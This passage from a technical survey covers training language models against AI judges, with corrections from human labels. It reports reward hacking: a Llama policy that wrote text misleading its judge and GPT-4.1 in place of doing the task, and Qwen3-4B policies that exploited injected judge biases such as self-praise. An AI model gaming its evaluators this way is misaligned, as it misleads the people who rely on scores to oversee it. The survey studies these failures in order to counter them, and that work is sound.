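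Despite the apparent success of reasoning judges, the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge consistently wrote text that misled the judge instead of doing the task. The researchers found this by reading about 100 of its outputs. The text also misled the gold judge, even after they rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern, and it misled GPT-4.1, the judge for the benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing in that benchmark, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

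The covariance identity helps explain how a gold score can fail in this way. The gold score can be written as Y + g, where g is the gold judge's error. The average of g changes at the rate Cov_t(g, S), so training against the smaller judge also increases the gold judge's average error if the two judges tend to overrate the same answers. They are likely to do so when one has learned from the other's reasoning. Consistent with this, policies trained against reasoning judges that had not learned from the gold judge's reasoning earned high rewards from their own judge but not from the gold judge. The 4B version of these judges had almost the same agreement as before, at 85.1.

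Liu and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a reasoning judge effective. This is true if effectiveness means a high gold score, but reading the Llama policy's answers showed that its high score didn't reflect quality. A gold judge from a different model family might not have detected this either, since GPT-4.1 didn't.

### Adding a known bias to a working reward

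Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the clearest test of which errors a policy learns to exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using Qwen3.5-27B to score answers against rubrics. In some runs, they added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a format, a tone or self-praise. They used the score without the bonus, which they call the clean reward, in place of a gold score.

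| Reward | Instruction-following benchmark | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge score | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With a bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| With a bonus for a format | 27.3 | not reported |
| With a bonus for a tone | not reported | 43.2 |

Training with the clean judge score as the reward raised the HealthBench result by 4.6 points and the instruction-following result by 1.6, although scores on a general writing benchmark fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.4 and 4.1. HealthBench is also graded by a model, so its result isn't direct evidence of what doctors or patients would prefer. Adding biases to the judge score reduced or reversed the gains. With bonuses for particular words or for a tone, the HealthBench result still ended above the starting model's.

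The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. It took between 68 and 478 training steps to start, depending on how the feature related to good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this relationship with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common among successful answers and below 1 if it is less common.

| Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
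|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |

The covariance identity predicts this pattern. Let p be the share of answers with the feature, and let D be the average clean score of answers with the feature minus that of answers without it. The added error is 0.5 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest, so its mean grows at the rate

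0.5 × p × (1 − p) × (D + 0.5).

Growth is fastest when the feature accompanies good answers (a high D), but it can still occur when the feature accompanies bad ones, as long as the loss in clean score is less than the bonus of 0.5. If the feature is rare, p is close to zero and growth is very slow. The researchers suspect that this is why the policy never exploited the bonus in the other two combinations, where the features were rare. Six runs are a small sample, but they agree with the formula in both datasets.

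How fast the exploitation then spread also depended on what the policy could do. In most runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The format bonus was the exception. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to use that format, it did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable model might therefore exploit some judge errors faster.

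A rare bias that a small human-labelled audit sample misses, like the one toward fake citations in the best-of-n example, can therefore still become the main thing the policy learns. Human labels on later checkpoints are more likely to reveal the bias, because by then the feature it favours is common.

### Direct preference training

Over-optimization can also occur without a separate reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers in which people or an AI judge preferred one to the other. It increases the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, compared with the starting policy. If a judge's scores determine the preferences, subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change which answer wins each pair, so it can't affect this training either.

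In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven settings of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate first rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, the 6.9B models usually did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Larger models were less prone to the decline, as was IPO, which showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters.

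The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold scores for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in √KL fitted them about as well. A length penalty changed the relationship between KL and win rate but didn't remove the decline.

We can solve the closed form for S(y), so each of these policies also implies a reward. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately this implied reward predicted which answer people preferred had almost no relation to the quality of the policy's own summaries. So a policy can rank a fixed set of answers correctly and still write worse ones.

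## Putting the human correction into the training objective

Human labels can change what a model learns from an AI judge if we use them to correct the training gradient. The judge's mean error is the same for every output, so it cancels during training. The gradient has one component for each model parameter, and the judge's errors affect some components much more than others.

### From one number to a gradient

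Reward models and DPO policies learn from pairs of answers. Let Y = 1 if people prefer the first answer and Y = 0 if they prefer the second. Let S be the judge's choice, coded the same way, and let e = S − Y as before. The margin, m, measures how strongly the model favours the first answer. In a reward model, m is the first answer's reward minus the second's. In DPO, m is β times the difference in log(π/π₀) between the first answer and the second, where π is the policy and π₀ is the starting policy.

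The loss on a pair is −log σ(m) if the label favours the first answer and −log σ(−m) if it favours the second, where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Its gradient is

(σ(m) − label) × ∇m.

Using the judge's label S instead of the human label Y changes this gradient by −e × ∇m. We can estimate the average change on a small labelled sample and remove it by adding the sample mean of e × ∇m.

In an invented example, each pair contains the same answer in markdown and in plain prose, in random order. People have no preference, but the judge picks the markdown version 80% of the time. The model has one parameter, θ, the reward it gives for markdown.

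| Markdown answer comes | Judge picks first answer | People pick first answer | Mean judge error | Effect of θ on the margin | Error × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 50% | +0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |
| Second | 20% | 50% | −0.3 | −1 | +0.3 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 | | +0.3 |

The mean judge error is zero, so PPI for averages would make no correction. But the error always pushes θ up. Training on the judge's labels alone ends at σ(θ) = 0.8, which gives markdown a reward of 1.39. Adding 0.3 to the gradient moves the end point to σ(θ) = 0.5, where the reward for markdown is zero.

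### The prediction-powered gradient

Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, use this idea at every training step. Their method, PP-SSL, works for any model that learns from a few true labels and many predicted ones. With a judge, one step looks like this:

1. Draw a batch of n items with human labels and a batch of N items without them.
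2. Compute the average gradient on the labelled batch with the human labels (G_human) and again with the judge's labels (G_judge).
3. Compute the average gradient on the unlabelled batch with the judge's labels (G_judge′).
4. Update the model with G_human + λ × (G_judge′ − G_judge).

As in PPI++, the bracket averages to zero because both batches come from the same source, so the update has the same expected value as G_human for any judge and any fixed λ. This holds at each step if the labelled batch is a fresh random draw, which Shoham and colleagues assume.

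The best λ depends on how noisy the judge's gradient errors are, which we don't know in advance. PP-SSL adjusts λ during training to keep the squared length of the update small. Since λ doesn't affect the update's expected value, a smaller average squared length means a smaller variance.

Shoham and colleagues tested the method on house prices, photographs of faces and small images, using predictors that performed poorly on one subgroup. In the test that estimated people's ages from photographs, about 700 images had true labels and 16,500 had predicted ones. Training on both sets pooled together did worse than training on the 700 alone, while training with the corrected gradient did better.

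*PPI-SVRG* (2026) connects this correction to stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG), an older method for speeding up training. SVRG occasionally computes the gradient on all the data and uses it to correct the noisy batch gradients that follow. Both methods subtract a noisy quantity and add back a better estimate of its average. In the combined method, the quality of the predictions determines how much error remains, but not how fast training approaches that level.

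### Debiased DPO

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to preference training with an AI judge. Its first method, debiased DPO (DDPO), starts from the DPO loss on the judge's labels and subtracts an estimate of how much those labels distort the loss. The estimate comes from pairs that both humans and the judge have labelled.

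On one such pair, the loss with the judge's label minus the loss with the human label is −e × m, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m. The debiased loss therefore simplifies to

(average DPO loss on the judge's labels) + (average of w × e × m on the human-labelled pairs).

The weight w is needed when the human-labelled answers come from a different source, such as an older public dataset. Let p be the source of the judge-labelled answers and h the source of the human-labelled ones. For a pair of answers y₁ and y₂, the weight is

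w = [p(y₁)/h(y₁)] × [p(y₂)/h(y₂)].

Suppose half of the judge-labelled answers use markdown, but only a fifth of the human-labelled ones do. If the sources differ in no other way, a human-labelled pair gets a weight of (0.5/0.2)² = 6.25 if both answers use markdown and (0.5/0.8)² = 0.39 if neither does. The weights average 1, but their variation reduces precision. The usual measure of effective sample size divides the number of pairs by the mean squared weight, so 1,000 of these human-labelled pairs are equivalent to about 410 unweighted ones.

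Weighting works only if the sources overlap. If h never produces tables and p often does, we can't learn how the judge treats tables by weighting the answers from h. The overlap condition rules this out by requiring p/h to stay below some limit for every answer.

For DDPO, Xia and colleagues assume that the starting policy gives every answer a probability of at least ε and that w is also at least ε. (As stated, this limits w only from below, although reweighting needs an upper limit too.) They then bound the gap between the trained policy's expected reward and the best achievable by a constant times

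(1/(β × ε)) × [√(v/N) + √(v × ν/n) + √ν × (error in the estimated weights)].

Here v measures how flexible the policy is, and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. The second term contains the factor √ν, so a judge that rarely disagrees with people needs few human labels to correct it. At a disagreement rate of 40%, √ν is 0.63, which reduces the term by only about a third.

The factor 1/ε makes the bound uninformative for ordinary text. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 1/ε answers can each have a probability of ε or more. A 100-token answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so 1/ε is at least about 10³⁰. The bound shows which quantities matter, but we can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

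### What the DDPO experiments tested

In the main sentiment test, Xia and colleagues trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used GPT-4o-mini's choice of the better continuation in each pair as the human label. They flipped a random 40% of these labels to simulate a poor judge, then restored the original labels on a random 20% of the pairs. They also ran a dialogue test with a real AI annotator, described below.

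| Win rate after training | Pooled labels | Debiased | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 40% random flips | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% |
| Dialogue, weak AI annotator | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

In the sentiment test, a separate classifier compared each policy's text with the starting model's. Debiasing closed 77% of the gap between training on pooled labels and training on all true labels.

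Random flips don't test systematic bias, though, because they weaken every preference by the same proportion, regardless of markdown, length or any other feature. If people always prefer one answer, that answer still wins 60% of the time after the flips. With enough data, ordinary DPO would learn the right direction from such labels, but with smaller margins.

The tests also omit the most important comparison, ordinary DPO trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels. The labels from a judge with 40% random errors have a correlation of about 0.2 with the true ones, so by the limit Dorner and colleagues derived for averages, they could raise the value of the human labels by at most 4%. Using the judge's labels at full weight, as DDPO does, can even increase the noise. At the start of training, the human-label gradient on a pair is ±0.5 × ∇m, with a mean square of 0.25 if we leave out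 ∇m. The correction is ±1 × ∇m on 40% of pairs and zero on the rest, with a mean square of 0.4. Some of DDPO's gain over pooled labels may therefore come from relying more on the true labels, and ordinary DPO would get that part of the gain by dropping the judge's labels.

The dialogue test is more realistic. Qwen3-1.7B acted as the judge, and the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B supplied the "human" labels. The two agreed 62% of the time, and the judge's errors are unlikely to be purely random. Debiasing closed 60% of the gap at a low sampling temperature, as in the table, and 53% at a higher one. Qwen3-30B-A3B also graded the final answers, so the result shows that DDPO recovers that model's preferences, including any biases it has.

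In these tests, the pairs with trusted labels were a random subset of the same dataset, so the correct weights were all 1. The results therefore don't show how well DDPO works with human labels from another source.

### Debiased IPO and doubly robust training

DDPO corrects a loss over a fixed set of answers. The second method from Xia and colleagues, debiased IPO (DIPO), tries to correct the judge on the answers that the policy currently writes. It maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to the starting policy's answer, minus a KL penalty. At each step, the policy and the starting policy both write answers, and the judge compares them. The method then subtracts the estimated judge error, which is an average of e over a fixed set of human-labelled pairs with the weights

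[π(y₁)/h(y₁)] × [π₀(y₂)/h(y₂)].

The full formula averages over both orders of the pair. Since π is the policy in training, a labelled answer's weight increases as the policy becomes more likely to write it.

The overlap condition now has to hold for the trained policy as well. Xia and colleagues assume that π/h and π₀/h both stay between ε and 1/ε. In exchange, their bound on the remaining shortfall depends on the judge's error only through the product

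(error in the estimate of h) × (error in the judge's preference probabilities).

If the errors are 0.2 and 0.3, this product is 0.06. It is zero if we know h exactly. But the theorem also assumes that both errors shrink towards zero, and a judge with a fixed preference for markdown doesn't meet that assumption no matter how many labels we collect.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) explains that a doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outcome with importance weights, and only one of the two has to be right. Here, the judge is the model of the outcome. If the judge is right, there is no error to correct, and if it is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes its error on average.

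Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, built a training method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), on the same principle. They first checked the estimator on film reviews, where they knew that labellers would prefer one policy to another 68.1% of the time. When they replaced the preference model with random numbers but kept the right starting policy in the weights, the estimate still became accurate as the data grew. When they used the wrong starting policy as well, the error stayed large and hardly shrank after 800 pairs.

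In the training tests, GPT-4o compared the answers. DRPO beat seven variants of DPO at summarizing Reddit posts, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. On the dialogue data, one version of DRPO did best, but another, which used a standard reward model for its preferences, was only about as good as DPO. This suggests that the quality of the scorer still matters in practice.

DIPO's results with a real AI judge were also mixed. Xia and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge for summaries and gpt-oss-20b as the trusted labeller and final grader. The two models agreed on 78% of pairs.

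| Training method | Win rate, temperature 0.1 | Win rate, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| IPO on pooled labels | 77.63% | 65.54% |
| Offline IPO, no correction | 76.66% | 74.55% |
| DIPO | 79.00% | 67.83% |
| DIPO with extra weight on trusted labels | 82.37% | 73.09% |
| IPO with all trusted labels | 84.27% | 82.71% |

The correction alone added 1.4 and 2.3 points to IPO on pooled labels. Giving the trusted labels extra weight added another 3.4 and 5.3 points. At the higher temperature, offline IPO without any correction did better than both.

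### ABC-Align: accepting bias to reduce noise

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, argue that insisting on an unbiased gradient is a mistake when human labels are scarce. However many judge labels we add, the variance of the prediction-powered gradient can't fall below

Var(G) × (1 − ρ²)/n,

where Var(G) is the variance of the human-label gradient on a single item, and ρ is the correlation between the human-label and judge-label gradients on the same items. Human labels alone give a variance of Var(G)/n, so the judge can multiply their value by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), the limit that Dorner and colleagues found for averages.

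The floor exists because G_human always has a weight of 1 in the update, and its noise depends on n. ABC-Align lets that weight vary:

update = a × G_human + b × G_judge′ + (1 − a − b) × G_judge.

Let B be the difference between the average judge-label gradient and the average human-label gradient. The update's bias is (1 − a) × B, and b affects only the noise. With a = 1, the update is unbiased and b corresponds to λ in PP-SSL. With a = 0 and b = 1, training uses the judge's labels alone.

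If there are unlimited judge labels, the value of a that minimizes the mean squared error of the update is

a* = |B|² / (|B|² + V/n),

where V/n is the variance floor. The minimum error is a* × V/n. Suppose V = 1 and |B|² = 0.01. With 100 human labels per step, a* is 0.5 and the error is half the floor. With 10,000 labels, a* is 0.99 and the gain is only 1%. Accepting bias therefore helps most when human labels are few and the judge is fairly good.

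Over a long run, though, noise tends to average out, while a bias pushes the model the same way at every step. In the markdown example, a = 0.5 would only halve the distortion. Training would end at σ(θ) = 0.65, or θ ≈ 0.62, so the model would still reward markdown. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bound retains this bias, and they develop a variant that reduces it to zero over time.

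ABC-Align has to estimate B from few labels. Squaring the observed difference between G_judge and G_human would overestimate |B|², because noise also contributes to the difference. For GRPO, the method splits the labelled batch into halves, computes the difference in each half and takes the inner product of the two differences. The noise in the halves is independent, so the product equals |B|² on average. For reward models and DPO, the method uses a similar split to adjust a and b gradually during training.

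### Results for reward models, DPO and GRPO

In the reward-model tests, Frankel and colleagues kept Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fixed and trained only the layer that outputs the score, using 80,000 preference pairs. With true labels on 1% of the pairs and random flips in 20% of the judge's labels, the model trained with ABC-Align scored the preferred answer higher in 77% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the true labels alone.

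They also replaced the random flips with real scoring models, whose mistakes correlated with features such as length and formatting. This is the best test of systematic bias in these experiments. True labels covered 5% of the pairs.

| Source of judge labels | Agreement with true labels | True labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
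| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with all four sources, even the untrained scoring layer in the last row. That layer agrees with people no more often than chance, so its labels should add nothing. PP-SSL gained nothing from them, but ABC-Align gained five points. ABC-Align also did better with the 74% judge than with the 82% one. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a side effect of mixing the gradients, such as less overfitting, or from chance.

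Another test compared fixed weights, with 5% true labels and 10% random flips. The best setting was an ordinary weighted average that gave the human-label gradient a weight of about 0.2 and the judge-label gradient 0.8, without subtracting anything. It reached about 69%, compared with 68% for ABC-Align's automatic weights and 67% for the best fixed version of PP-SSL. Pooling all labels equally would give the human labels a weight of only 0.05. So anyone considering a debiased loss should first try giving the human labels more weight. (These scores are hard to reconcile with the 77% that ABC-Align reached with fewer true labels and more flips, unless the training settings differed.)

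For DPO, Frankel and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs, again with 10% random flips. With 5% true labels, accuracy on held-out pairs was 72% for ABC-Align, 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for pooled labels and 64% for the true labels alone. With 30% true labels, accuracy rose to 75% for ABC-Align and 68% for the true labels alone.

This accuracy measures how well the policy's implied reward ranks existing answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that this kind of accuracy is a poor guide to what a DPO policy generates. The "true" labels also came from GPT-4 rather than people, since they were based on UltraFeedback's ratings.

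The GRPO test did measure the policy's own answers. The model trained on grade-school mathematics problems, making eight attempts at each. A noisy reward model scored the answers to every problem, and a program also checked whether the answers to a small share of the problems were correct. ABC-Align calculates the GRPO advantages separately for the two kinds of score and mixes the resulting gradients. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of held-out problems when the program checked 5% of the training problems, and 75.2% when it checked 30%. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

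GRPO also needs new labels at every step, because the policy keeps writing new answers for the trusted scorer to grade. Grading takes almost no compute when the scorer is a program that checks arithmetic. If people graded eight answers to each of 16 prompts at every step, 500 steps would require 64,000 ratings.

### Why the Goodhart effect remains

At best, a debiased loss works as well as true labels on every training pair, and true labels don't prevent over-optimization. Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons, so there was no judge bias to remove, yet optimizing against the proxies still eventually lowered the gold score. The proxies had learned only from a limited sample of ordinary answers.

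Human labels on ordinary answers have the same limitation when we use them to correct a judge. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers contains a convincing fabrication that the judge overrates. A random sample of 1,000 human-labelled answers has a 90% chance of containing none, and the correction then has no effect on the judge's preference for fabrications. In the other 10% of samples, fabrications are at least ten times as common as in the policy's answers overall, so the correction is far too large. The method is unbiased because these errors average out over many repetitions, but we only train the model once.

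Weights like those in DIPO and DRPO are meant to help once the policy changes, by giving more influence to labelled answers that resemble its new ones. In the reinforcement learning section, one policy's share of fabrications rose from 1% to 91%, and its real quality ended at 0.16 while the judge gave it 0.98. If we reweight 400 human-labelled answers from the starting policy to match the final one, each fabrication gets a weight of about 91. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how many fabrications the sample happens to contain, which is four on average.

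| Fabrications among the 400 labelled answers | Estimated quality | Estimated quality with weights capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 6 | −0.25 | 0.85 |

With the expected four, the estimate is exactly right, but nearly half of all samples have two or fewer, or six or more. Capping the weights makes the estimate much steadier but almost useless, since it would rate this policy at about 0.9. Both DIPO and DRPO limit extreme weights in practice. Xia and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming the limits are too wide to have any effect.

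The loss of precision grows exponentially with the KL divergence. The mean squared weight is at least exp(KL), so n labelled answers give at most the precision of n/exp(KL) unweighted ones. At a KL divergence of 10, that is at most one effective label for every 22,000. Real answers are also harder to reweight than those in the example, which treats all fabrications as interchangeable. The weights apply to exact texts, and a trained policy may write fabrications that share almost no sentences with the labelled ones. Even small differences in token probability compound over a long text. If the trained policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the weight on the whole answer is about 17,000.

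A flexible model can also exploit the correction. In ordinary DPO, the gradient on a pair shrinks as its margin m grows, and by m = 5 it has fallen to 0.7% of its maximum. In DDPO, a labelled pair on which people prefer the first answer and the judge prefers the second adds −w × m/n to the loss, and this term keeps falling at the same rate however large m becomes. If the model can recognize these few pairs and raise their margins without affecting the others, it can lower the training loss without limit while learning nothing general about the judge's errors.

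The proof that the gradient is unbiased requires the current parameters to be independent of the labelled batch, which stops being true once training reuses the same labels. Choosing the parameters with the lowest estimated loss then favours those that happen to suit the labelled sample, as in the winner's curse. Lowering λ in PP-SSL weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it. More direct safeguards are to make few passes over the labelled pairs and to stop when the loss on a separate set of human labels begins to rise.

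The GRPO version of ABC-Align avoids part of the problem because the trusted scores always come from the current policy's answers. If fabrications reach 5% of those answers, a new random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. With a = 1, the update has the same expected value as if the trusted scorer had graded every answer, so training no longer rewards the judge's errors on average. If a is below 1, training still rewards some of those errors. This protection lasts only if new outputs are labeled throughout training.

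## Measuring the result and deciding where to spend human labels

Best-of-n selection and training favor outputs that the judge overrates. An unbiased estimate of quality doesn't change this, because the judge still decides which outputs win. The estimate can reveal the resulting loss of quality, but only if people label outputs that the selection or training produced.

### An outdated correction

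In the earlier chatbot example, the judge passed 80% of replies and humans passed 72%, so the correction was 8 percentage points. Suppose the company now trains the chatbot against this judge, and the judge passes 95% of the new version's replies.

| Estimated pass rate | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Judge with the old correction | 0.72 | 0.87 | +0.15 |
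| Fresh human labels for each version | 0.72 | 0.70 | −0.02 |

The old correction subtracts the same number from both versions, so the apparent gain is 15 points with or without it. In reality, the mean judge error has grown from 0.08 to 0.25 and the chatbot has become slightly worse.

Reusing the judge's old error rates doesn't help either. With the earlier sensitivity of 0.944 and specificity of 0.571, the error-rate method estimates the new pass rate at 101%. This impossible value is a sign that the old rates may no longer apply, although sampling error in them could also produce it. If the judge had passed 90% of replies, the method would have returned a plausible 91%.

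Fiedler shows that PPI++ can't avoid this problem. If the labels are for a different model's outputs, PPI++ is unbiased only when the judge's error rates are the same for both models and the weight λ is 1/J, which turns it into the error-rate method. A chatbot counts as a different model after training, because training changes the kinds of mistakes the judge evaluates.

Suppose the company labels 400 random replies from the new version. Human labels alone give 0.70 with a margin of 0.045, which rules out 0.87 but not the old 0.72. The company learns that the old correction is wrong, but not whether quality fell.

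The judge can't narrow this interval much. After training, it fails only 5% of replies, and even if all of those are bad, its squared correlation with the human labels (ρ²) is only 0.12. By Dorner and colleagues' limit, using the judge can then help no more than collecting 14% more human labels would, compared with about 50% more before training.

### How many labels detect a drop

Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of size d between two versions, using a 5% significance test. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as a detection. The true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for this to happen 80% of the time. With a pass rate p near 70% and separate random samples, the number of human labels per version is

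n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d².

For a five-point drop, this is 7.84 × 0.42/0.0025, or about 1,300. If the judge has ρ² = 0.335, as in the worked example, unlimited judge scores reduce the number by a third.

| Drop to detect | Labels per version, humans only | Labels per version, with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 | 220 |
| 5 points | 1,320 | 880 |
| 2 points | 8,230 | 5,470 |

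The last column assumes the judge is equally informative about both versions. If ρ² falls to 0.12 for the trained version, detecting a five-point drop takes about 1,020 labels per version. Having people label both versions' answers to the same prompts can save more labels. If the two sets of labels have a correlation of 0.5, about 660 prompts are enough without a judge.

Growth in the judge's error is often much easier to detect than a loss of quality. In the example, the mean error rose by 17 points while quality fell by two. If the judge fails no good replies after training and the company still has its original 400 labels, 100 fresh labels have about a 95% chance of showing that the error has grown. With a small audit of each checkpoint, we can therefore detect that a correction is out of date long before we could measure a small change in quality.

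In the normal model from the reinforcement learning section, quality and judge error rise together, so a larger judge error isn't by itself a reason to stop training.

### Choosing among many versions

Teams also use corrected means to choose between versions of a system. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* describes a search company that compared two new variants with its existing system, using 100 human labels and 8,400 judge scores. The corrected estimates put one variant first, and an A/B test confirmed the ranking, with that variant raising daily sales by about 4%. The judge alone couldn't separate the variants, which the paper attributes to an upward bias that inflated all three systems' scores similarly. But an equal bias would preserve the differences between systems, so the judge must also have blurred them in some other way.

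When many versions are compared, the winner's curse returns even though each corrected mean is unbiased. Suppose 20 systems are equally good and each corrected mean has an independent standard error of 0.018, about the standard error from PPI++ with 400 labels. The highest of 20 standard normal draws averages 1.87, so the winner's corrected mean is too high by 1.87 × 0.018 = 0.034 on average. The ordinary 95% interval around the winner's mean misses the true value about 40% of the time, because it misses whenever any of the 20 estimates is more than 1.96 standard errors too high.

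This is still much milder than selecting by raw judge scores. Fresh labels for each version remove the judge's bias, so the overstatement comes only from sampling noise and grows slowly with the number of versions. With 1,000 equally good versions, the overstatement would be 0.058. Selection can still favor versions that benefit from mistakes the human graders share.

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner, then label a new random sample of its outputs as a holdout and report only that result. In the example, 400 new labels would add 5% to the 8,000 already collected and give an unbiased estimate with a margin of 0.035. The sample is no longer a holdout if we then use its result to choose again.

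Without new labels, we can widen the intervals. For all 20 intervals to be correct at once with 95% probability, each margin must be about 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96, or 0.054 instead of 0.035. The winner's interval is then valid however we chose the winner. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) develops intervals that account for the selection, including when we keep several top options instead of one.

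Neither remedy makes a close choice more reliable. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulates two models whose true scores differ by half a percentage point. Its correction reduces the inflation in the winning score, but the ranking remains uncertain. If the versions are that close, picking the wrong one makes little difference, and price or speed may be a better basis for the decision.

Reusing the same prompts to tune a system creates a related problem. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for systems whose developers have searched over many prompts or configurations.

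1. End the search and freeze a shortlist of configurations.
2. Take a separate pool of test items and split it repeatedly into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. In each split, use the scoring part to give better configurations more weight, and measure the weighted result on the held-out part.
4. Average over the splits, and compute intervals that include the uncertainty from choosing the weights.

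In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, this kind of reporting sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned system beat its default settings. However, the method estimates the performance of a weighted mixture of configurations, which may differ from that of the top configuration. In the main experiments, each weight is proportional to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1. Two configurations that score 0.75 and 0.65 then get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, which is close to choosing between them at random. A team that will deploy only the top configuration can measure its performance more directly on a fresh holdout.

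### Spreading labels to estimate an average

Random sampling is hard to improve on by much when estimating an average, but sampling within groups of outputs with similar judge scores can help. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as a starting point. We score all outputs, divide them into bins by score, and draw a random sample from each bin in proportion to its size. We use the judge's scores only to form the bins, and calculate the estimate by averaging the human labels in each bin and weighting each bin's average by the bin's size.

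In the chatbot example, the judge's two verdicts form two bins, with human pass rates of 85% and 20%. With 320 labels in the first and 80 in the second, the variance is

(0.8 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 × 0.80)/400 = 0.000335,

which gives a margin of 0.036, the same as PPI++ with 400 labels. Stratifying the sample captures the gain that PPI++ would otherwise obtain by correcting the estimate, so doing both adds almost nothing.

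Liu and colleagues tested this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems from the AttributedQA dataset, revealing labels for a quarter of the items. Without the ten score bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and nearly three times as high for one AttributedQA system. With the bins, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. On one dataset with 100 labels, using ten bins per task category left most bins with two labels each, and five bins worked better.

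Giving more labels to bins where the judge seems uncertain is riskier. This rule lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but its effects ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave answers in the top bin scores of almost 1, although humans approved only 77% of them, and the rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to five. Training against a judge pushes more outputs into the top bin, so the rule is especially unsafe after optimization.

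Some methods first label a small pilot sample to learn where people and the judge disagree. The pilot labels then influence how many more labels each bin gets, and therefore their own weight in the final average, which can bias it. Simply pooling all labels produced nominal 95% intervals that covered the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. RobustASI, a published method that selects individual items to label, beat its own random-sampling control for 18 of the 19 systems but beat the simple stratified average for only four.

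A sampling rule can improve the estimates for most systems and still be worse at identifying the best one. With 250 labels per system, proportional sampling identified the best of the 19 systems in 99.1% of trials, compared with 97.2% for the uncertainty-based rule. With 100 labels per system, the figures were 89.9% and 85.8%. The uncertainty-based rule may have done worse because it made the estimates much less accurate for two systems, and one large error can change which system ranks first.

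The best way to split a budget between human labels and judge scores depends on their prices. Landesberg and Narayan derive a rule for their calibration method that the labelled sample's share of the variance should equal the labels' share of the budget. In one setting, with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, about 90% of the uncertainty came from calibration, so they judged that more of the budget should have gone to labels.

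Applying the same algebra to PPI's variance formula gives

n/N = √[(Var(e)/Var(S)) × (cost of a judge score/cost of a label)].

If a label costs $1 and a judge score costs $0.01, the company in the worked example needs about ten judge scores per label. It had 10,000 scores for 400 labels, or 25 per label, which was more than it needed. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a method for deciding, item by item, whether the expensive rating is worth buying.

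### Sending uncertain cases to people

Human labels can also improve individual decisions directly. In best-of-n, we could let the judge choose for most prompts and have people choose for the rest. This works best if we can predict which prompts would gain the most from a human choice.

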